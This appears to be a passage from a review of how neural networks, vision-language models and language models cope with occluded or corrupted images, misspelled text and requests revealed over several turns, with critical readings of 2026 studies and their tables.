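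In one experiment, replacing a recurrent network's internal values after the first step with values from an image that had a different occluder made the network worse at naming the hidden object, but no worse at naming the occluder. People showed a similar effect, naming hidden objects correctly 76.5% of the time after seeing the occluder on its own and 72.5% after seeing an unrelated object, although only 41 of 182 participants passed the quality checks.

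A network could get this benefit without recurrence if information about the occluder is available before the network identifies the hidden object. Kang and colleagues also built feedforward networks that identified the occluder at an earlier layer and the hidden object at a later one. These identified the hidden object more accurately than networks with the reverse order, even though both identified it at the same depth.

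### Recurrence, denoising and normalisation

A simpler mechanism may sometimes do as well as recurrence. Raju (2026), in *Geometric Reliability of Neural Population Codes*, simulated networks with 50 input channels and 100 output units and compared three ways to stabilise their responses. If h is the response before any correction, Q is a matrix that pulls a response towards the stored patterns, and a sets the strength of the correction, then the corrected response z is

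- feedforward denoising: z = (1 − a)h + aQh
- divisive normalisation: z = h / (1 + a√mean(h²))
- associative recurrence: z = h + aQ tanh(z), which the network solves by repeated updates

Raju tuned the three mechanisms to the same signal-to-noise ratio on complete cues, then removed up to 75% of each cue. The table compares recurrence with the other two mechanisms at 75% dropout. Positive values mean recurrence did better.

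| Measure | Recurrence minus denoising | Recurrence minus normalisation |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity to the full-cue response | +0.036 | −0.033 |
| Share of responses closest to the right pattern | +0.016 | 0.000 |
| Reliability across repeated trials | +0.064 | +0.036 |
| Agreement with the correct distances between patterns | +0.053 | +0.041 |

Recurrence was significantly better than denoising on all four measures, but not significantly better than normalisation on any. The tests were one-sided and could detect only an advantage for recurrence. On the first measure, the p-value of 0.976 implies that a test in the opposite direction would have given a p-value of about 0.025 before correction for multiple comparisons, so normalisation may have been better on that measure.

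The normalisation formula divides every unit's response by the same number. This changes the overall strength of the response but not its pattern, so it cannot fill in a missing part. The formula still performed about as well as recurrence, which suggests that the uncorrected response already contained most of the information needed.

These results come from only 10 of the 20 simulated networks. Raju excluded a network if any of its recurrent responses at 75% dropout failed to settle within 500 updates. The other two mechanisms need no repeated updates and never failed, so recurrence caused every exclusion. The comparison therefore only shows how well recurrence works in networks where it always settles, and someone building a network cannot know in advance whether it will be one of them.

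Only 14 of the 1,600 responses from the excluded networks failed. Counting all 14 as errors would lower recurrence's average accuracy across the 20 networks by at most 0.44 percentage points, less than its 1.6-point lead over denoising. But the comparison also leaves out the other 1,586 responses, which could have raised or lowered that lead. Raju could have kept all 20 networks by scoring whatever response each had reached after 500 updates.

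### Transformers and masked sequences

A transformer can combine distant pieces of evidence without repeating a computation. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Capability and Interpretability of Transformers on Multi-Task Recurrence*, trained transformers to continue number sequences. In the simplest, each number is the sum of the previous two, with totals wrapping around to zero at 127. The researchers replaced some of the numbers with a special marker that showed where the gaps were. They did this only when the visible numbers still determined the answer, so every error was avoidable.

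Longer gaps made the task harder. With up to eight consecutive numbers hidden, two-layer models struggled with some sequences, but adding layers or widening the existing two let models learn them. Depth mattered more when the model also had to work out which of two rules a sequence followed. Of four models tested, only the one with six layers succeeded. The others had two or four layers, and they included a two-layer model that was four times as wide.

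Some of that apparent limit came from training. A four-layer model failed on a two-rule task with 10% masking when it trained on everything at once, but it exceeded 98% accuracy when it learned the unmasked sequences first. It also succeeded when it learned the rules one at a time with masking throughout.

Chen and colleagues argue that a model can predict the next number without reconstructing the hidden ones. Suppose a sequence includes 13, 21, a hidden number and then the number to predict. The model could work out that the hidden number is 34 and add 21 to get 55. It could also double 21 and add 13, which gives 55 without finding the hidden number.

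To find out which visible numbers a model used, researchers gave it random numbers and fitted a formula to its answers. For three patterns of gaps, the fitted formulas matched 90.0–98.8% of the answers and used numbers further back than the usual two. These tests used two-layer models, so they do not show how deeper models handle gaps.

The fitted formulas also cannot rule out reconstruction in the two-layer models. If a model adds 13 and 21 to get the hidden number and then adds 21 again, its answer is twice the second number plus the first, and the same holds for any other pair of numbers. A model that calculated the answer directly, without working out the hidden number, would produce the same fitted formula. A better test would check whether the hidden number can be read from the model's internal values, and whether changing those values changes the prediction.

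### CT reconstruction before and after retraining

A study of medical imaging shows how training can change which architecture looks best. A CT scanner measures X-rays passing through the body from many angles, and a reconstruction method turns the measurements into an image. In *Agentic Autoresearch for CT Reconstruction*, Maier, Kachelrieß and colleagues (2026) had an AI agent program and tune 26 such methods. One test used simulated breast scans with few viewing angles and no noise.

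The researchers scored each method by how much it reduced the error of a standard reconstruction called filtered back-projection. A score of 1 is perfect, and 0 means no improvement. After ranking the methods on clean scans, they added mild noise to the test measurements, about 1–2% where the body absorbed the most X-rays. They tested the models trained on clean scans on these noisy measurements, then retrained each trainable method on scans with matching noise and tested it again.

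| Method | Clean scans | Noisy scans, clean training | Noisy scans, noisy training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised dual-domain denoiser | 0.895 | 0.000 | 0.958 |
| ITNet | 0.893 | 0.578 | 0.938 |
| Learned primal-dual | 0.723 | 0.935 | 0.936 |
| Hammernik 2017 | 0.627 | 0.702 | 0.610 |
| Bilateral filter, not retrained | 0.276 | 0.842 | 0.842 |

The models' ranking on clean data barely predicted their ranking under unseen noise. The rank correlation between the two was 0.04, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. Retraining raised the correlation with the clean ranking to 0.61, restoring much of the original order.

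The denoiser had the best score on clean scans and the worst possible score on noisy ones, then came first again after retraining with noise. Its architecture could handle the noise, so its failure came from training only on clean scans. The learned primal-dual method, which repeatedly compares its image with the scanner's measurements, scored well on noisy scans without training on any, and retraining barely changed its score. Architecture therefore made a large difference on unfamiliar noise but little difference once both methods had trained on it.

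Maier and colleagues attribute learned primal-dual's robustness to its use of the scanner's physics at each step. ITNet does the same, but its score fell from 0.893 to 0.578, so using the physics cannot be the whole explanation.

Learned primal-dual's score rises from 0.723 to 0.935 with noise, but this does not mean that its images improved, because the standard reconstruction also gets worse with noise and becomes easier to beat. Scores can be compared within and between the two noisy columns, but not between clean and noisy scans.

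The study also tested only one level of noise, and the methods ranged in size from 22 parameters for the bilateral filter to about 470,000 for the denoiser. Retraining kept the settings that had worked best on clean scans, which may explain why some methods, such as Hammernik 2017, got worse.

### Requirements for a fair comparison

To compare architectures fairly, researchers should train them on the same data, including any data used for pre-training. Modi and colleagues' transformer, for example, handled occluded video well only when it started from pre-trained weights. Researchers should also train each architecture both with and without the damage used in the test. In the CT study, the denoiser scored 0.935 below learned primal-dual after clean training and 0.022 above it after noisy training, so the difference between the two architectures depended on whether the training data was noisy.

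Architectures being compared also need to be trained with the same augmentation. A modern training recipe helped Burgert and colleagues' ResNet-50 on shuffled images. If they had used that recipe on a transformer instead, the gain could easily have looked like an effect of architecture. An augmentation may also help one architecture more than another, although the developmental curriculum raised shape bias in both convolutional networks and transformers.

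Network size is hard to hold fixed because it can mean parameter count, depth or computation. Running a recurrent network for ten steps instead of one adds no parameters but requires about ten times as much computation. A feedforward network can match the recurrent network's parameter count or its depth, but usually not both. Kang and colleagues therefore tested many sizes and plotted accuracy against parameter count and depth separately. Researchers who compare only two networks can usually match only one of these measures, and should report the other.

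The architectures should be trained for the same amount of time, unlike in Wiemann and colleagues' ImageNet experiments. That time should be long enough for the slower learner, or the comparison could still mislead. Chen and colleagues found that one-layer transformers took much longer to learn than two-layer ones. Plotting accuracy throughout training would show whether a network had stopped improving or was still improving when training ended. Each architecture should also get the same number of tuning attempts, and its average should include failed runs.

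## Large pretrained models on damaged images, garbled text and incomplete requests

Training on web data, which includes damaged images and misspelled text, seems to help large pretrained models handle some kinds of damage, but recent models are still much less accurate when images are warped or words are mistyped. When a request is incomplete, a model may answer before it has the information it needs.

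### Diverse data as an explanation

CLIP, a model trained on web images and their captions, is a standard example of robustness from broad pretraining. It differs from an ordinary ImageNet classifier in both its training images and its objective, which is to match images with captions instead of predicting fixed categories.

The argument for data is that a varied collection makes every fragile cue unreliable. If the collection includes dogs in fog, in sketches and in badly compressed thumbnails, a model cannot identify all of them by fine fur texture. Training on such a collection amounts to mixture training, though nobody chose the mixture. The training objective alone does not have this effect, because a model that learned to match captions to sharp studio photographs could still rely on texture.

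Comparing CLIP with an ImageNet classifier cannot show whether the training data or the objective explains a difference in how they handle degraded images, because the two models differ in both. A fair test would train the same architecture on the same images, once with captions and once with category labels, then keep the objective fixed and change the images.

Training data is unlikely to fully explain how well these models handle damaged images. *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models* (Erol, 2026) cites two studies of CLIP. Tu and colleagues compared 84 CLIP models and found that the architecture of the image network strongly affected sensitivity to blur. Bao and colleagues found that CLIP's features vary less from image to image as corruption becomes more severe, both within and between categories. Web training therefore does not prevent damage from weakening the distinctions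 that CLIP uses.

### Vision-language models on damaged images

*VLM-RobustBench* (Saxena, Suglia and Minervini, 2026) tested 11 open vision-language models released in 2025 and early 2026, with 4 to 30 billion parameters. It altered the images in 49 ways, 42 of them at three severities, which gives 133 settings. The questions came from MMBench, which mostly tests perception, and MMMU-Pro, which has harder questions from academic subjects. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy each model family lost on MMBench at the highest severity.

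| Alteration | Qwen3-VL | InternVL3.5 | Gemma 3 | Molmo2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sixfold enlargement | 28.7 | 30.6 | 32.1 | 33.5 |
| Elastic warping | 25.3 | 26.3 | 23.5 | 24.7 |
| Zoom blur | 10.9 | 13.4 | 13.3 | 9.7 |
| Pixelation | 6.1 | 13.0 | 11.4 | 8.3 |
| Shot noise | 5.1 | 12.4 | 12.9 | 5.6 |

Enlargement caused the largest single drop, 33.9 points, lowering Molmo2-8B from 88.4% to 54.5%. The heaviest JPEG compression lowered the Qwen models' scores by 0.3 points and the InternVL models' by 0.6. This fits the argument about training data, since compressed pictures are common on the web and elastic warps are rare. But Saxena and colleagues did not examine the training data, so the link is an inference.

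The enlargement result is hard to interpret because Saxena and colleagues do not say whether they cropped the enlarged images back to their original size. If they did, only about 1/36 of the scene was left, and much of the loss in performance was unavoidable. If the models received the whole enlarged image, they still had everything in the original, and the loss was avoidable. The paper's formal definition gives original and altered images the same dimensions, which suggests a crop.

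Some of the other alterations can change the correct answer, so they are not degradations in the sense used here. Turning images upside down lowered scores by an average of 10.3 points, and inverting their colours lowered them by 10.1. A vertical flip moves the object at the top of the picture to the bottom, but the scoring still used the original answers. Saxena and colleagues suggest that the models have strong biases about orientation, which may explain part of the drop.

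Saxena and colleagues also argue that visible severity is a poor guide to difficulty. Their main example is glass blur, which shuffles neighbouring pixels and blurs the result. The mildest version caused an average loss of 8.1 points, more than many other alterations caused at their strongest. For the Qwen models, the loss shrank from 7.0 points at low severity to 4.1 at high severity. However, the only setting they list for glass blur is the width of the blur. A wider blur may smooth over the shuffled pixels, in which case the severity scale may be in the wrong order.

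A model can answer some questions without seeing the image at all. Saxena and colleagues therefore divide the loss by the benefit of having an image:

relative corruption error = [A(0) − A(s)] / [A(0) − A(no image)].

Qwen3-VL-30B scored 90.7% on MMBench with clean images and 43.0% with none, a difference of 47.7 points. Enlarging the images lowered its score by 29.4 points, or 62% of that difference. On MMMU-Pro, having the images raised the average model's score by only 11.9 points, so a small drop there when images are degraded is weak evidence of robustness.

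Longer reasoning did not make up for the damage, and its benefit almost disappeared. On clean MMMU-Pro images, Qwen3-VL-8B scored 35.2% when it answered directly, while the version trained to reason at length scored 50.0%. After the sixfold enlargement, they scored 26.3% and 26.9%.

Model size did not reliably predict robustness either. Qwen3-VL-4B and Qwen3-VL-30B each lost more than a tenth of their clean accuracy in 3.8% of the settings, compared with 9.8% for InternVL3.5-4B. Saxena and colleagues suggest that architecture is decisive, but the model families also differ in training data and methods.

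### When damage seems to help

Mild damage occasionally raises a model's accuracy. *Diagnosing Corruption-Induced Reliability Failures in Vision-Language Models* (Sui, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark, BENCH-C, to test whether such gains are real improvements. It has 849 multiple-choice questions, with 19 types of corruption at five severities. Sui and colleagues chose questions on which three small models changed their answers as severity changed, so failures are probably more common in BENCH-C than in ordinary use.

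They look at the probabilities behind each answer. Let p be the probability that the model gives to its chosen answer, and let r be 1 if that answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The mismatch between confidence and correctness is

C = |r − p|.

Their score is the fall in C when the image is damaged, so a negative score means the mismatch has grown. The score includes extra penalties if the model becomes more certain while C rises, or less certain while C falls. Suppose a question has four options, and damage to the image lowers the right answer's probability from 0.7 to 0.4, which is still the highest. Accuracy is unchanged, but C rises from 0.3 to 0.6, so the score is −0.3.

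Averaged over all corruptions, all 13 models lost accuracy, from 4.0 points for Falcon2 to 11.5 for Qwen2.5-VL, which had the highest clean accuracy at 66.7%. About 12% of all answers changed from right to wrong and 5% from wrong to right. Accuracy rises when the second group is larger, which can happen by luck because a model that changes a wrong answer will sometimes choose the right one.

Sui and colleagues report that mild corruption can raise accuracy while making the probabilities worse, but do not give the size of the gains. Saxena and colleagues found average gains of under half a point, which they warn may be noise.

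The hidden deterioration in BENCH-C is also fairly small. Answers that stayed right or stayed wrong had average scores of about −0.02, compared with −0.71 for answers that changed from right to wrong. Weighted by how often each case occurred, the unchanged answers account for about a fifth of the total decline in the score, so most of the decline comes from changed answers, which an accuracy measure can also detect.

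Two closed models had similar drops in a smaller, 100-question test. GPT-4o (2024) started at 68.0% and lost 7.6 points, while Qwen3-VL-Plus (2025) started at 67.9% and lost 8.4. Neither is a current frontier model, so these figures do not show how today's best systems handle damaged images.

### Compressed models

Developers make models small enough for phones and similar devices by using fewer parameters or storing each one in fewer bits. Erol compared a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL stored in 4 bits with SmolVLM2, which has 500 million parameters stored in 16 bits. On 100 images that both models had handled correctly, moderate Gaussian blur lowered each model's accuracy to 97%. Three errors each are too few to reveal a difference between the models, and because they differ in size, precision and architecture, the comparison can't isolate the effect of any one of these.

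Erol then ran the larger model in 16 bits, and it scored 97% both with and without blur. Storing a model in 4 bits may make it more sensitive to blur, or the difference may come from how the images were chosen. Erol had selected images that the 4-bit version got right, so its score could only fall. The 16-bit version got three of them wrong without blur, so it could gain some answers while losing others. Choosing new images without reference to any model's answers would avoid this problem.

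The 4-bit model's confidence would not have been a useful warning either. On 2,000 questions about undamaged images, its average confidence was 99.9%, but only 55.6% of its answers were right.

### Misspellings and tokens

In 2018, Belinkov and Bisk showed that character noise could break neural translation systems. *Typoglycemia under the Hood* (2025), a paper on words with scrambled letters, cites several later studies that found similar weaknesses in transformers. It also cites Heigold and colleagues, who found in 2018 that training on noisy text could reduce the damage. In the tests it reviews, GPT-4 (2023) was the most robust model and tolerated misspellings almost as well as people do. Results from more recent tests on reasoning problems are less favourable.

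A small misspelling can greatly change a language model's input because most models receive text as pieces called tokens rather than as letters. A tokeniser cuts the text into tokens using a fixed vocabulary of common strings, and the model looks up a learned list of numbers for each one. "Problem" might be a single token, while "porblem", with two letters swapped, might become "por", "ble" and "m". The model can connect these three tokens to the intended word only if it learned to do so from its training data.

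A byte-level model instead reads the numeric codes for the characters, usually one byte per English letter. The strings "problem" and "porblem" are then both seven bytes long and differ in only two places. This avoids the splitting but does not guarantee a correct answer, because the model still has to learn that both strings mean the same thing, and perfectly spelled training text would give it no examples of that.

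Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning*, measured how typing errors affect models' answers to four sets of questions covering reading, common sense and mathematics. They altered 10% of the words, either by replacing one character with one from a neighbouring key or by swapping two adjacent characters. The table gives average accuracy on the four sets.

| Model | Clean text (%) | Neighbouring key (%) | Swapped characters (%) |
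|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, standard (2026) | 90.8 | 81.5 | 85.8 |
| GPT-5.4, thinking (2026) | 90.5 | 75.8 | 81.8 |
| GPT-4o (2024) | 87.8 | 79.8 | 81.8 |
| Qwen3.5-9B (2026) | 86.9 | 73.2 | 70.2 |
| Gemma-2-9B (2024) | 80.4 | 68.0 | 63.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B (2024) | 69.6 | 55.0 | 53.9 |
| Mistral-7B (2024) | 58.8 | 47.6 | 45.9 |

Neighbouring-key errors lowered GPT-5.4's score by 9.3 points in its standard mode and by 14.7 points when it reasoned at length first. As with the damaged images, extra reasoning did not compensate for the errors. OpenAI has since released newer models, which may behave differently.

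Making a model larger does not reliably protect it from garbled text. *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors* (2025) tested 18 open models with typing errors based on the keyboard layouts of different languages. Both small and large models performed noticeably worse, especially on tasks that required reasoning or longer answers. Zhu and colleagues found that swapping characters lowered the score of a model with 70 billion parameters by 13 points on school mathematics problems.

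In the smaller models too, scores fell most on mathematics. Qwen3.5-9B scored 84.5% on clean problems, 70.6% with neighbouring-key errors and 56.9% with swapped characters. It scored 84.0% when fillers such as "um" were added, so longer text alone did little harm.

Some of the loss in mathematics may be unavoidable. If the swaps applied to numbers as well as words, 48 could become 84, and no reader could tell what the original was. Consistent with this, Zhu and colleagues report that numbers dominated the failures on these problems and that spell-checking did not reliably restore accuracy. Repeating the test with errors only in words would show how much of the loss the models could have avoided.

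### Evidence on token splitting

Zhu and colleagues attribute most of the damage to token splitting, but their most direct test only weakly supports this. In that test, they ran Llama-3.1-8B on 500 mathematics problems and compared text containing errors with clean text padded to the same number of tokens.

| Text | Average tokens | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 59 | 69.4 |
| Clean with padding | 62 | 66.2 |
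| Neighbouring-key errors | 62 | 64.2 |
| Swapped characters | 62 | 68.2 |

The model scored two points lower with neighbouring-key errors than with padding, a difference of only ten problems. It scored higher with swapped characters than with padding, even though swapped characters split the words just as much. The losses were also much smaller than in the main test, where the same model at the same error rate scored 51.8% with neighbouring-key errors and 42.0% with swapped characters.

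Zhu and colleagues therefore rely more on a statistical analysis of 4,160 examples. Answers were more likely to change from right to wrong when the errors caused more splitting, even after adjusting for length. This is a correlation, and splitting could also be more common when an error occurs in a rare word that matters to the answer.

Zhu and colleagues also altered Llama-3.1-8B's internal computation while it read misspelled problems. Misspelled fragments received a disproportionate share of the model's attention weight. Restoring only the attention pattern from the clean text reduced accuracy further. Restoring only the content of the clean tokens recovered 56% of the lost accuracy, and restoring both recovered 71%.

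One likely reason is that clean attention directs the model to positions that no longer hold the right content. Restoring both recovered about half of the loss in Mistral and Gemma, but the estimate for Qwen was too uncertain to interpret. Each condition used only 100 problems.

A model can also flag an error in its input. *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026) reports that GPT-4.1-nano (2025) began several answers to misspelled legal questions by pointing out a likely typo, although the prompt asked only for the answer. In these preliminary tests, typos still lowered accuracy across the models. Detecting an error is not enough to recover the meaning, but it does allow a model to respond with a clarifying question.

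### Requests revealed in stages

A model should answer a misspelled request, since it usually still contains the user's meaning. If a request is missing information needed for a correct answer, the model should ask for it.

Laban and colleagues (2025) studied what happens when users supply the missing details later. Chen, Wu and Leskovec (2026), in *Found in Conversation*, describe the design. (They are a different team from the Chen and colleagues who studied number sequences.) Each task comes in three versions with the same information:

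- **Full:** the original instruction, in one message
- **List:** the same details as bullet points, in one message
- **Staged:** one detail per message, over a conversation

The 15 leading open and closed models of the time performed 39% worse on average in staged conversations than with single messages. The list version serves as a control. If a model does well on it, splitting the instruction has not removed any information, so the loss in the staged version must come from how the information arrives.

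For example, a user might ask for Ana's weekly pay, then say that she earns £15 an hour, then that she worked 38 hours, and finally that the last three hours were at double pay. After the second message, her pay can't be calculated yet, so the right response is to ask for her hours. After the third, £570 is a reasonable answer. After the fourth, the right answer is £615, and a model that still outputs £570 has failed to use information already in the conversation.

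Chen and colleagues follow the same procedure in their tests. A second language model plays the user and selects which detail to reveal next. If the tested model gives a wrong answer, the conversation continues until the model answers correctly or the details run out. The staged version therefore allows several attempts, but models still do worse on it.

*What if LLMs Ate Their Words* (2026) lists three typical signs of failure: early attempts to answer, unsupported assumptions and reliance on previous replies. In the first two, the model fails to ask for missing information. The third can cause errors even after the user has supplied everything, because the model builds on its own earlier guess.

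Chen and colleagues trained models to correct these problems in two steps:

1. Train the model on example conversations in which it waits or asks for a missing detail, and answers only once it has everything.
2. Use the original model's behaviour on the list version to teach the trained model how to answer at the end of a staged conversation.

The first step taught models to wait, but they then tended to wait too much. The second step trains the final answer, when both versions contain the same information. At each token of that answer, the loss is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two sets of predicted probabilities. AugMix uses the same kind of measure to make predictions agree. Dai and colleagues' speech recogniser also learned from a teacher, but its teacher received video frames that the student lacked. Here the teacher has the same information as the student, presented more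 conveniently.

Chen and colleagues tested five models from 2024, with 3 to 14 billion parameters, on school mathematics. Before training, the models performed at least 31% worse when they received a problem in stages than when they received it in a single message. After training, they reached 92–100% of their original single-message performance and closed 75–100% of the gap. The second measure is stricter. For example, a model that scored 80% with single messages, 50% in stages and 74% in stages after training would reach 92.5% of its single-message performance but close only 80% of the gap.

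These gains suggest that the models could already solve most of the problems and that the staged format kept them from doing so. But training used the same kind of mathematics problem and the same staged format as the test, and the models needed some further training to do well on database queries and software commands. The study also does not show whether current frontier models still have the gap, and the 39% average is for models from 2025 or earlier.

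A single score for a whole conversation cannot show whether a model failed to ask for missing details or failed to use the ones it was given. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (October 2026) introduces a benchmark that labels each point in a conversation as either answerable or still missing necessary details. It has 1,661 such points from 423 conversations about mathematics, short programs and turning data into sentences. In 21% of the original conversations, the user gave all the necessary details early, so a model could not do well just by waiting for the last message.

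Eight people checked the labels and repeatedly found details wrongly marked as necessary that only confirmed what a reader would assume anyway. In the pay example, a message saying that Ana had no unpaid breaks might be one of these. Whether a request is incomplete therefore depends partly on which assumptions are reasonable, and a model that asks about every assumption would be tiresome to use.
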